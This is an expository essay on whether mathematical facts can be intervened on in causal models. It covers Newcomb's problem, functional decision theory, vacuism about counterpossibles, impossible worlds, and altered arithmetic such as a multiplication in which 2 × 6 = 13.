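# Interventions on mathematical facts in causal models

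## Counterfactuals, causal models and the reason for altering a theorem

A causal model is a set of variables, with an equation that gives the value of each variable that depends on others. To answer a "what if" question, researchers set one variable to a new value, leave the equations for the other variables unchanged and work out the consequences. The variable they set usually stands for something that could have gone differently, such as whether a patient took a drug. Some philosophers and decision theorists want to treat mathematical facts the same way. But the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 is 7,336 and could not have been anything else, so it is unclear what it would mean to set that sum to 7,337 and look for the effects.

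One reason to alter a theorem in a causal model comes from the philosophy of science. If a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one, it ought to make sense to ask how the physical fact would differ if the mathematical fact were different. Another reason comes from decision theory, because an agent's choice and someone else's prediction of it may both depend on the output of the same mathematical function.

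### Counterfactuals and the closest possible worlds

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something false were true, such as "If Suzy had not thrown the rock, the bottle would not have broken." In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, the philosophers Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) find three steps in every theory of how to evaluate such a sentence. One chooses some facts to hold fixed, changes the fact that the if-clause is about, and follows the change through the facts left free. In Suzy's case, one might hold fixed the past up to the moment before the throw, suppose that she keeps the rock in her hand, and work out what happens to the bottle.

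Most of the difficulty in evaluating a counterfactual is in choosing what to hold fixed. If we ask what would have happened to the bottle had Suzy not thrown, we can't hold the whole future fixed along with the past, because the bottle would still end up in pieces. Nor can we hold the throw itself fixed, since we would then be supposing that Suzy both threw and did not throw. Baron and colleagues offer no general rule for what to hold fixed. On their account, the right choice depends on the context and the reason for asking.

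The best-known theory of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, makes the scheme precise using possible worlds. These are ways the world could have been, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* explains. The theory ranks them by their similarity to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) writes f(w, A) for the set of worlds most similar to world w in which A holds. "If A were so, C would be so" is true at w exactly when C holds in every world in that set. Stalnaker lets the set contain at most one world, so either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" is always true. Lewis allows ties, so both can be false. He need not say of an untossed fair coin that it would have landed heads if tossed, or that it would have landed tails.

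Similarity between worlds is hard to define. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, although a world in which he presses it and a faulty circuit prevents the holocaust seems far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis replied in 1979 by revising how different respects of similarity are weighted, choosing the weights to fit the counterfactuals that people already accept. The answers the closest-worlds rule gives therefore depend largely on a judgement about which respects of similarity matter.

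No such judgement can help with a theorem, because there are no worlds in which it is false, and so none to rank. Philosophers commonly hold that the truths of pure mathematics are necessary, which in this framework means true in every possible world. Leitgeb (2018) argues for this view in *Why pure mathematical truths are metaphysically necessary*. Mathematicians can restate any claim of current pure mathematics as a claim about sets. For instance, "0 < 1" becomes the claim that the empty set is a member of the set whose only member is the empty set. A set with different members would be a different set, so facts about membership do not vary from world to world. The sets that mathematics needs also exist in every world, because they are built up from the empty set alone. By contrast, the set whose only member is Socrates might not have existed, since Socrates might not have. Longer statements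 of set theory combine claims about membership and identity using words such as "not", "and" and "all", and Leitgeb shows that statements combined in these ways also have the same truth value in every world. The same therefore holds for every statement of pure mathematics.

One can reject some of the argument's premises. Leitgeb assumes that standard mathematics is true, and he concedes that the role he gives to set theory is philosophically controversial, though he thinks a similar argument might work directly for the natural numbers. The argument also covers only pure mathematics, not the applied statements of science and engineering. Most writers on altered mathematics, including Baron and colleagues, simply assume that mathematical truths are necessary.

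Suppose someone says, "If 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337, a working calculator would display 7,337." The set of closest worlds where the sum is 7,337 is empty. Any claim about all members of an empty set is true, so the rule counts the sentence as true. For the same reason, it counts as true the sentence that the calculator would display 12. Vacuism is the view that accepts this result. Anyone who hopes to learn something from altering a sum has to reject vacuism or find another rule.

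The impossibility of changing a theorem is, by itself, a weaker objection than it may seem. Baron and colleagues point out that nobody can change the past either, yet people reason counterfactually about Suzy's throw, because they can suppose a change without carrying it out. They take more seriously the worry that nobody can even entertain a mathematical falsehood. Their reply, which they admit is flat-footed, is that people can entertain both the truth and the falsity of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), even though one of the two is impossible.

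### Causal models and interventions

Causal models yield counterfactuals without ranking worlds. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2025), gives the usual formal definition of a causal model. A model lists its variables and the values each can take. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that fixes its value given the values of the rest. If the dependencies never run in a circle, the exogenous values determine all the others, and one can compute them by solving each equation after the ones it depends on. A diagram of the model has an arrow from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y.

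The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows that point into X in the model's graph. The change can affect variables downstream of X, meaning those that depend on X directly or through others, but not the causes of X. The entry compares an intervention to the minor "miracle" that, in Lewis's account, makes the if-clause of a counterfactual true while leaving the past as it was.

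The three steps of Baron and colleagues all have a counterpart in this procedure. One holds fixed the exogenous values and all but one equation, changes that equation, and solves the system again to follow the change. Once the model is specified, what to hold fixed is no longer a matter of judgement, because whoever drew the arrows has already made that judgement.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a decision problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, brought mathematical facts into this discussion. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already predicted her choice and left. If the predictor expected her to take only the opaque box, the predictor put the million in it, and otherwise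 left it empty. Dollars stand for how much the agent values each outcome.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, draw the problem as a causal graph. Its variables include the agent's disposition, the prediction, the contents of the opaque box and the act. Adding one variable for whether the predictor gets it right on this occasion, one can write the model as follows:

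- Act = Disposition.
- Prediction = Disposition if Accuracy is "right", and the opposite if Accuracy is "wrong".
- Box = full if Prediction is "one box", and empty otherwise.
- Payoff = $1,000,000 if Box is full, plus $1,000 if Act is "two boxes".

Disposition and Accuracy are exogenous, and Accuracy is "right" with probability 0.99 whatever the disposition. In the causal graph, arrows run from Disposition to both Act and Prediction, from Prediction to Box, and from Box and Act to Payoff. No arrow runs from Act to Box. The act and the contents of the box are correlated only because both depend on the agent's disposition.

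Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected results, supposing the agent learns she has performed it. It weights each outcome by Pr(outcome | act), the probability of the outcome given the act. If she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently by mistake, since they give $990,000 for the same product a few pages later.) If she takes two, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, provided she was not already certain she would take two. If she was, the probability of a full box given one-boxing would be undefined.

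Causal decision theory recommends the act that would bring about the best expected results. In a causal model, this means weighting outcomes by Pr(outcome | do(act)). Let p be the agent's probability, before she acts, that the opaque box is full. The intervention do(Act = one box) replaces the equation Act = Disposition with Act = one box. Disposition, Accuracy, Prediction and Box keep their values because none of them depends on Act. The box is still full with probability p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. The intervention do(Act = two boxes) also leaves p unchanged, so two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The two values are $990,000 and $991,000 if p is 0.99, and $10,000 and $11,000 if p is 0.01. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she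 will usually get only $1,000 by following the theory.

The two theories use the same payoffs and the same correlations. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the quarrel stems from the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, they suggested that both sides could use the same formula for expected value and disagree only about whether the agent's act counts as an intervention. The disagreement would then be about the facts of her situation. If she is convinced that she is intervening, she will believe that no arrow runs from Disposition to Act in her own case. The two ways of calculating then agree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

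However, treating the act as an intervention has a drawback, because the predictor can then no longer be 99% accurate for both acts. Under do(Act = one box), the predictor is right exactly when the box is full, which has probability p. Under do(Act = two boxes), it is right exactly when the box is empty, which has probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 0.5. The causal decision theorist can reply that this is as it should be, because the predictor's record concerns acts that arose from dispositions in the usual way, and she is asking what her act can still affect.

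Whether that answer is satisfying depends partly on whether her low winnings count against her reasoning. The traditional defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the decision theorist James Joyce, is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people and that a rational person should not feel reproached by it. They reply that the predictor rewards the predicted act, however the agent arrived at it, and that anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. They also note that a causal decision theorist would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction. In the model, if she could perform do(Disposition = one box) early enough, Prediction and Box would change along with Act, and her expected payoff would be $990,000 instead of $11,000. But by the time she stands in front of the boxes, she can no longer change her earlier disposition.

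### From the disposition to a function

The correlation could arise without any psychological disposition if the predictor carries out the agent's own reasoning in advance, on paper or in a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 on each, both display 7,336, although neither influences the other. They agree because they compute the same function, which doesn't require a shared history of calculator-making. A calculator designed by humans would agree just as well with one that aliens had built at the other end of the universe.

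The same holds for the agent and a predictor who computes what she computes. One could therefore replace Disposition with a variable for the output of the function they both compute, with arrows to Act and to Prediction. Intervening on that variable would change the act and the prediction together, and with them the contents of the box. The predictor would remain reliable in both scenarios, and the output of a function, unlike the disposition, is not an event that happened earlier. Functional decision theory calls for this intervention.

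The new variable is a problem because it stands for a mathematical fact. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that once "the function" names the particular function the agent actually uses, mathematics determines its output for a given input. If it returns "one box", it could not have returned "two boxes". Asking what would have happened if it had is asking about a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose if-clause could not have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a world with the other output is no more possible than one where 6,288 plus 1,048 is not 7,336. They call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory.

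Standard causal models do not supply the missing account. Halpern observes that "all mathematical facts must be true in all causal models", so a theorem can take only one value. He is interested in explanations, such as why 4,373 is the sum of two squares, and to accommodate them he allows models that mathematics rules out, including one in which 4,373 is not prime. An agent making a decision is in a similar position to someone who has not yet checked whether a number is prime. Until she finishes reasoning, she does not know which of the two outputs is impossible, and she wants to compare the consequences of both.

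## Whether suppositions contrary to mathematics have content

The agent can use a comparison of the two outputs to decide only if supposing the impossible one has some consequences and not others. If "were the function to return 'two boxes', the opaque box would contain X" is true whatever X is, she learns nothing from it. Philosophers disagree about whether any such sentence is false, though they have mostly debated this using simpler examples from arithmetic and geometry.

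### The argument for vacuism

A countermathematical is a counterfactual whose if-clause denies a mathematical truth. Under Stalnaker and Lewis's closest-worlds rule, every such sentence is true, because no possible world makes its if-clause true and so none can be a counterexample. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, the philosopher Williamson reaches the same result without ranking worlds. He assumes that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make the if-clause true and which of those also make the then-clause true. If the if-clause is impossible, there are no worlds of either sort, so all counterfactuals with impossible if-clauses, called counterpossibles, have the same truth value. One of them, "if 17 were composite, 17 would be composite", is trivially true, so they all are.

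Williamson also argues from a link between counterfactuals and necessity. If A could not hold without B, then it seems that B would hold if A did. An impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without B, whatever B is. Williamson has a further reason to keep the principle, because he uses it to explain how people know that something is necessary. On his account, they suppose the opposite and find that it leads to a contradiction.

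A third argument, which Lewis put in a single sentence, relies on the logic of counterfactuals. If a supposition were true, then it would be true, and so would everything that follows logically from it. A self-contradictory supposition logically implies everything, so if it were true, everything would be true. This argument is narrower than the other two because it applies only to suppositions that contradict themselves. "6,288 + 1,048 = 7,337" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, not itself, and one can derive a contradiction from it only by holding those axioms fixed.

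Countermathematicals have content, in the sense of having a meaning, even if vacuism is correct. Williamson, a vacuist, points out that we understand such a sentence by understanding its parts, as we do any other, and that we can understand it without knowing that its if-clause is impossible. He accepts that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5. Andrew Wiles could not have used that sentence to shorten his proof of the theorem, because a step in a proof must be known to be true, and nobody could have known this one was true without first proving the theorem. But under vacuism, countermathematicals all have the same truth value, and an agent comparing outputs needs their truth values to differ.

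### Impossible worlds

The best-known counterexample to vacuism concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes and squaring the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle using only ruler and compass. The construction is impossible. If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would not have known. It therefore seems true that they would not have cared and false that they would have, but vacuism makes both claims true.

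The example comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who argued in *Impossible Worlds* (1997) that we can use impossible worlds to reason about impossible situations, much as we use possible worlds to reason about possible ones, without great metaphysical or logical drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* defines them in more than one way, including as ways things could not have been and as worlds where the laws of logic fail. A world where a false sum is true is impossible under the first definition, whether or not the laws of logic fail there.

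In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) set out a simple theory of this kind. They divide a set of worlds into possible and impossible ones. At a possible world, the logical words behave as usual, so "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so "A and B" can be true there while A is false. For each sentence A, a relation R_A links a world to those where A holds and other things are equal. "If A were so, B would be so" is true at a possible world exactly when B holds at every world to which R_A links it.

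Two worlds are enough to make a counterpossible false. When R_A links the actual world to a single impossible world where A is true and B is not, "if A, then B" is false at the actual world.

The theory drops Lewis's rule that we may always draw logical conclusions within a supposition. Berto and colleagues regard this as a gain, because under the rule they would have to accept that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. They keep the rule for possible suppositions by requiring that, when A is possible, R_A never links a possible world to an impossible one. Reasoning about Suzy and her rock is therefore unchanged.

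Williamson is suspicious of this mixture. He asks how people could have come to use a conditional whose logic changes so sharply in the rare cases where the if-clause is impossible, given that they notice no change in how they think about it. He also objects that the non-vacuist has to restrict the swapping of names for the same thing. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. "6,288 + 1,048" and "7,336" likewise refer to the same number, but if we could always swap them, supposing that the sum is 7,337 would amount to supposing that 7,336 is 7,337, which sounds like a different and far stranger supposition.

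Williamson holds that such swaps fail only when we are talking about how people represent things, as in reports of their beliefs, whereas counterfactuals are about the things themselves. Berto and colleagues reply that swaps also seem to fail in claims that one fact holds in virtue of another, which are not about anyone's representations. They accept the rocket inference because the rocket could have stayed on course, so the inference involves no impossible worlds.

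This theory gives little help in deciding which countermathematicals are false. Almost any collection of sentences is true at some impossible world, so the answer depends on which worlds R_A selects. Berto and colleagues leave that selection to the context in which someone utters the sentence. Impossible worlds make it coherent to say that some countermathematicals are false, but we still have to judge what to hold fixed.

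### Proofs by contradiction

Williamson thinks that the best evidence for vacuism comes from mathematics. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician may suppose that p is the largest and consider p! + 1, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p, plus one. Dividing this number by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1. So if there were no primes beyond p, p! + 1 would have no prime factor smaller than itself and would be prime. But it is larger than p, so it would also be composite. The mathematician concludes that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite, and so there is no largest prime.

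The mathematician's counterfactual at the end of this reasoning ought to be true. But the non-vacuist preserves the intuition about Hobbes by appealing to worlds where the impossible supposition holds and its absurd consequences do not. In such a world, p could be the largest prime without p! + 1 being both prime and composite, so the counterfactual would be false.

One reply is that the proof contains no real counterfactual. On this view, the mathematician means only that a contradiction follows from the assumption, and uses "would" to mark the assumption. Williamson agrees that one can write the proof without counterfactuals, but he considers them a natural and legitimate way to give it. He thinks anyone who calls them loose speech should explain why mathematicians, who reason carefully, find them compelling.

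Berto and colleagues prefer a different reply. During a proof, people hold the rest of arithmetic fixed, so the counterfactual is true in that context. In a discussion of finitism, where someone might entertain the idea that there is a greatest number, speakers no longer hold fixed that every number has a successor, so it could be correct to say that there would then be a greatest prime.

Williamson answers that one can reject almost any valid argument by appealing to context. He also expects that, if context could let us set aside standard arithmetic, people would do so on reaching a conclusion as absurd as "both prime and composite". Instead, they still find the argument compelling.

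*Against Vacuism* (Dickson, 2022) argues that the two sides use counterfactuals for different purposes. Someone may use a counterfactual to test whether its if-clause is true, or may suppose the if-clause, true or not, to see what would follow. The proof about primes is a test. Even if every counterpossible used for testing is true, those used for supposing may not be. The second use fits the agent in Newcomb's problem, who wants to see what would follow if her function returned "two boxes". If she held all of mathematics fixed, she would instead be trying to refute that hypothesis. But the distinction does not determine which parts of mathematics she should stop holding fixed.

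### Unreliable intuitions and expert practice

Vacuists must explain why the first sentence about Hobbes seems false if it is true. Williamson attributes this to a rule of thumb. People assess "if A, then B" by supposing A and then judging B, and once they have accepted "if A, then not B", they reject "if A, then B". The rule is reliable when A is possible, because B cannot be both true and false in any possible situation. When A is impossible, both conditionals can be true, so the rule can lead people to reject a true one.

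He applies this to "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3." The sentence seems false, because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3, but it can also be deduced. Since 288 is 3 × 96, if 3 divided 289, it would also divide their difference, 1, and therefore 289 + 1, which is 290. Williamson, who argues similarly from 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1, thinks people accept the first consequence they reach and then stop looking.

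Because such rules work unnoticed, their errors feel as intuitive as their successes. A philosopher who relies on intuition may therefore fit a theory to errors, as *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains. However, this rule does not match all the intuitions. Berto and colleagues observe that "if it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does the version ending "it would not be Tuesday". Someone using the rule would reject one of these only after accepting the other. Williamson's broader account, on which people judge the then-clause directly, does better only if they would reject both "it is Tuesday" and "it is not Tuesday" under the same supposition.

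Several non-vacuists have turned from intuitions about odd sentences to scientific practice. Dickson discusses an example from the philosopher Peter Tan. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom combined classical and quantum assumptions that contradict each other, so it could not have been true. Physicists can still reason that, had it been true, they would have observed a certain angular momentum for an electron in its lowest energy state. They observe zero instead, and conclude that the theory is false. A vacuist must also accept that, had the theory been true, they would *not* have observed the predicted value. Dickson expects physicists to deny this. But refuting Bohr's theory requires only the first counterfactual, which vacuists also accept, so the example counts against them only if physicists really do reject the second.

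In 2018 the philosopher Matthias Jenny argued that good practice in computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems an algorithm can solve, requires both true and false counterpossibles. *The counterpossibles of science* reports and criticises this claim. No algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether the program eventually halts. Nor can any algorithm determine, for every sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "not", "and", "all" and "some"), whether it is valid, meaning true however one interprets its non-logical terms.

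Computability theorists ask which other problems one could solve with an "oracle", an imaginary device that answers every question of one of these undecidable kinds. An oracle for validity would solve the halting problem, since for each program one can write a sentence that is valid exactly if the program halts. But it would not be enough to determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. Jenny therefore counts "if validity were decidable by an algorithm, halting would be too" as true, and the same claim about arithmetical truth as false.

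A vacuist can answer that the theorems behind these judgements contain no counterfactuals. They are ordinary necessary truths about what a machine can compute when it has access to a given set of answers. The example is still useful to anyone who wants to reason from an impossible supposition. The oracle adds a definite set of answers and leaves the ordinary steps of computation alone, so mathematicians can prove what follows and what does not without judging which impossible world is closest. Nobody has stated equally precisely what changes and what stays the same when a sum is altered.

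### What biologists say about fractional rabbits

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2023), in *Counterpossibles in science*, tested how scientists judge such sentences. They recruited biologists through universities and social media and analysed answers from 86 of them, half of whom had doctorates. The survey used the logistic equation for population growth:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, r its intrinsic growth rate and K the carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so a population of rabbits that satisfied it would at times contain a fraction of a living rabbit. Participants in the survey read an explanation of the difference between what the laws of nature rule out and what is impossible in the strictest, "metaphysical" sense. They first judged whether such a population was possible, then judged two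 counterfactuals about rabbits that satisfied the equation's assumptions.

The first sentence was that the population would eventually equal the carrying capacity, and 51 of 76 participants (67%) judged it true. The second was that the population would eventually go extinct, and 54 of 68 (79%) judged it false, excluding 16 who said they did not know. Those who explained their answers mostly appealed to the mathematics of the model. Nobody gave the impossibility of fractional rabbits as a reason for judging either sentence true.

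Some of those who rejected the first sentence wrote that the population would approach K without ever reaching it. This is correct, although McLoone and colleagues treat it as a misunderstanding. A solution that starts between zero and K keeps getting closer to K but never equals it at any finite time. The scoring mistake does little to weaken their main conclusion, since these participants were also following the equation.

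The study bears less directly on vacuism. In 35 of the 69 reported answers about the kind of possibility involved, participants counted fractional rabbits as metaphysically possible, so for them the sentences were not counterpossibles. Their judgements about extinction did not differ detectably from those of participants who thought such rabbits impossible (p = 0.33), though a sample of 68 could easily miss a modest difference. The supposition is also consistent with mathematics. It is impossible because of what rabbits are, and McLoone and colleagues say that their theory of impossible worlds gives no guidance on if-clauses that are mathematically impossible.

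They concede that the biologists may have used Williamson's rule of thumb, but object that he would have to count the rejection of the extinction sentence as an error, although it rests on correct mathematical inference. A vacuist could reply that the correct inference is from the equation to the survival of the population, and that the further step from "the population would survive" to "it is false that it would go extinct" is in dispute. The study therefore gives good evidence that scientists reason as non-vacuists expect, but much weaker evidence that this reasoning is correct.

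### Three readings of a mathematical supposition

Some of the disagreement may arise because people can interpret a mathematical supposition in more than one way. For example, someone who sees a calculator display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, but has not checked the sum, might say, "If it turns out that the sum is 7,337, this calculator is faulty." She holds the display fixed, as part of her evidence, and asks what else she would have to believe. She could also say, "If the sum were 7,337, this calculator would have displayed 7,337." Now she holds fixed that the calculator works and lets the display change.

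The "turns out" reading expresses ordinary uncertainty. Mathematicians use it about open conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis. Williamson sets such readings aside because he is asking whether something could have been so, regardless of what anyone knows. For the agent in Newcomb's problem, the difference between the two readings resembles the difference between conditioning on her act and intervening on it. She can be uncertain what her function returns, and ask what she would learn by finding out, without supposing that it returns something other than what it actually returns.

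A sceptic may suggest that the second speaker is really talking about words. On this verbal reading, supposing that 17 is composite means supposing that people use "17" for some other number, such as 18, or "composite" for some other property. That is possible, because words could have had different meanings.

Baron and colleagues test this proposal on the Riemann hypothesis. We can suppose that the hypothesis holds and work out the consequences, and we can do the same for its negation, although one of the two suppositions is impossible. On the verbal reading, whenever we consider the impossible one, we are considering a situation in which "the Riemann hypothesis" refers to a different claim. But we seem to be considering the same hypothesis in both cases. Also, no one yet knows which supposition is impossible, so on this reading no one could tell which of their own thoughts was about language.

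Kocurek and Jerzak proposed a subtler account in 2021. They evaluate a countermathematical at pairs, each consisting of a world and an interpretation of the words, rather than taking it to describe a community that speaks differently. "If A, then B" is true if B is true at the reasonable pairs that make A true, with both clauses read under the pair's interpretation. For example, someone can suppose that intuitionistic logic is correct by reading "not" and "or" as an intuitionist does. On that reading, "A or not A" is not always true. Kocurek reports that this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds do for sentences built from simple statements, logical connectives and counterfactuals, although the two diverge in richer languages.

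On this account, we can understand the supposition without believing in worlds where arithmetic is different. But the account doesn't settle what calculators would display if the supposition were true. Let "+" stand for an operation just like addition, except that it gives 7,337 for 6,288 and 1,048. If we pair this interpretation with the actual world, calculators still display 7,336, and they get the "sum" wrong. If we pair it with a world where people have built calculators to perform the new operation, they display 7,337. Both pairs make the if-clause true. Functional decision theory requires the second kind, in which physical systems follow the altered function. Kocurek acknowledges that the range of possible interpretations is vast and that people consider only a few reasonable ones, so the account is not yet a complete theory.

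### Whether 17 would still be 17

Anyone who wants to alter the fact itself has to explain why the altered number is still 17. Ordinary counterfactuals raise the same question. Baron and colleagues use the example of Malcolm Turnbull, who was prime minister of Australia when they wrote. When we ask what would have happened if he had not become prime minister, we have to explain why the person we are imagining is still Turnbull and not someone else.

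One familiar answer is that the imagined person counts as Turnbull because he resembles the actual Turnbull closely enough, for instance in his looks and political background. Similarly, a composite 17 could keep many of the properties of 17, such as coming between 16 and 18 and being the number of the Star in a standard tarot deck. Another answer, from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that we stipulate whom we are talking about, rather than inspecting an imagined situation and then trying to identify the people in it. Baron and colleagues see no reason why we can't also stipulate that we are talking about 17.

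Turnbull's case differs in one respect, because he could have existed without becoming prime minister. If 17 is essentially prime, nothing composite could be 17, and stipulation cannot change that. Leitgeb's argument for the necessity of mathematics uses a similar premise, that a set with different members would be a different set. Baron and colleagues respond that it is far from clear that all of a number's mathematical properties are essential to it. They add that, even if all of them are, the verbal reading still fails the test of the Riemann hypothesis.

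The objection is more pressing for functions than for numbers. In set theory, a function is commonly identified with the set of its input–output pairs, so a function that returned a different output for the same input would be a different function. On that view, supposing that *this* function returned "two boxes" means supposing that a set has a member it could not have had. A non-vacuist who accepts impossible worlds can grant this and keep their position, because essential properties limit only what is possible, and the supposition was already impossible. Someone who rejects impossible worlds can imagine the agent computing another function, but that changes a fact about the agent, not the mathematics.

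## How one altered sum spreads through arithmetic

Assume that some countermathematicals are false, and that someone who supposes 6,288 + 1,048 to be 7,337 really is supposing something about those numbers. She must still decide what happens to other sums, such as whether 6,288 + 1,049 would become 7,338 or stay 7,337. Arithmetic facts are so closely connected by implication that changing one requires changing others, and there is more than one way to choose which others to change.

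### From 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1

Baron and colleagues show what can go wrong with an argument that Williamson gave in a similar form:

1. 5 + 7 is 12, so if it were 13, 12 would be 13.
2. Subtracting 12 from both sides, 0 would be 1.
3. For any numbers m and n, m × 0 = n × 0, since both are 0. If 0 were 1, m × 1 would therefore equal n × 1, so m would equal n.

Every number would then equal every other, so a calculator could display any number and be right. An agent who supposed a false output in this way would learn as little from it as she would under vacuism.

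Baron and colleagues answer that the argument holds too much fixed. Suppose John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot, and someone asks what would have happened had he worn a blue one. It would be a mistake to reason that, since he wore a green jacket, the blue jacket would have been green, and so green would have been blue. The supposition changes the colour of the jacket he wore. Likewise, anyone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 should normally stop assuming that it is 12. We can keep both assumptions, just as we can ask about a jacket that is blue and green at once, but we rarely mean to ask that.

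If the jacket had been different, the green one would clearly have been somewhere else, but it is less clear what else would change if the sum were different. Perhaps 5 + 7 would no longer be 12, or subtraction would stop working, or m × 0 could differ from n × 0. Baron and colleagues doubt that this difference is deep. They think the mathematical case requires the same kind of decisions, even if it requires more of them or harder ones.

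Giving up 5 + 7 = 12 is not enough, because other facts imply it. The Peano axioms, the usual axioms of arithmetic, include two rules for addition, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1 (listed in Vermeir's *Inconsistency-Adaptive Arithmetic*, 1999). By the second rule, 5 + 7 equals (5 + 6) + 1, which is 11 + 1, or 12. Anyone who keeps the rules, 5 + 6 = 11 and 11 + 1 = 12 can therefore still derive 0 = 1 as before.

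### Holding less fixed

Baron and colleagues propose a procedure for finding out how much of number theory to give up. One makes the desired change while holding part of the theory fixed, and checks whether a contradiction follows. If it does, one holds less fixed and tries again, stopping at a maximal amount that can be held fixed without contradiction. If there is more than one such amount, one picks whichever is of interest in the context.

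They apply the procedure to the supposition that 2 × 6 = 13, which they chose because the fact that 13 is prime helps explain why some cicadas have 13-year life cycles. If one holds ordinary multiplication fixed, the supposition leads to contradictions. The product of 2 and 6 would be both 12 and 13. Halving both sides of the equation would make 1 × 6 equal 6½ as well as 6. And since any multiple of 13 should have the factors of 13, 6 would have to divide 26, which it does not.

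Baron and colleagues' solution is to keep the numbers and change multiplication. The new operation, written ⊗ here, agrees with ordinary multiplication for every pair of numbers except 2 and 6, for which it gives 13 instead of 12. They mention no order for the pair, so 6 ⊗ 2 is also 13.

This operation is consistent, because a function only has to give each input a single output, and any choice of outputs defines a function. Baron and colleagues call the change a "surgical strike" on 13, and say that ⊗ will preserve the theorems of multiplication except where changing the factors of 13 disrupts them.

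That disruption affects numbers other than 13. No n now satisfies 2 ⊗ n = 12, so 12 is no longer even, although 4 still divides 12 and 2 still divides 4. 13 has become even, so 13 and 14 are consecutive even numbers.

### Kasirzadeh's derivation of 12 = 13

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that the altered multiplication leads straight back to contradiction. Her derivation uses only small numbers:

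- 2 ⊗ 6 = 13 and 2 ⊗ 3 = 6, so 2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 13.
- 3 ⊗ 4 = 12 and 2 ⊗ 2 = 4, so 2 ⊗ 2 ⊗ 3 = 12.
- Therefore 12 = 13.

The products in Kasirzadeh's derivation have no brackets. With brackets, the 13 comes from 2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), which is 2 ⊗ 6, and the 12 comes from (2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3, which is 4 ⊗ 3. These two expressions must be equal only if ⊗ is associative, meaning that the grouping of the factors doesn't matter. People leave out the brackets in ordinary multiplication because it is associative. But ⊗ is not, so the two values can differ without contradiction, and her derivation shows only that a law of multiplication fails.

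She rejects several ways out. One could forbid replacing an expression with an equal one, but Baron and colleagues rely on such replacements themselves. One could remove 12 from the numbers, but that would leave a gap in a sequence built by adding 1 each time. One could deny that 2 ⊗ 3 is 6 or that 2 ⊗ 2 is 4, but that would take the altered arithmetic even further from the arithmetic scientists use. She does not consider giving up associativity, although ⊗ as defined is already not associative.

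Changing the single product 2 ⊗ 6 from 12 to 13 breaks general laws of arithmetic. The associative law fails for every number c greater than 2, since (2 ⊗ 6) ⊗ c is 13c, while 2 ⊗ (6 ⊗ c) is 12c. The distributive law, which lets one multiply a sum by multiplying each part and adding the results, also fails. For example, 2 ⊗ (3 + 3) is 13, but (2 ⊗ 3) + (2 ⊗ 3) is 12.

Kasirzadeh also says that ⊗ violates the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, by which every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way. This is not quite right, because every number still has exactly one list of prime factors under ⊗, namely its ordinary prime factors with each 13 replaced by 2, 2 and 3. But a list no longer always identifies a single number. The list 2, 2, 3 now belongs to both 12 and 13, and one has to know how the factors are grouped to tell which number they give.

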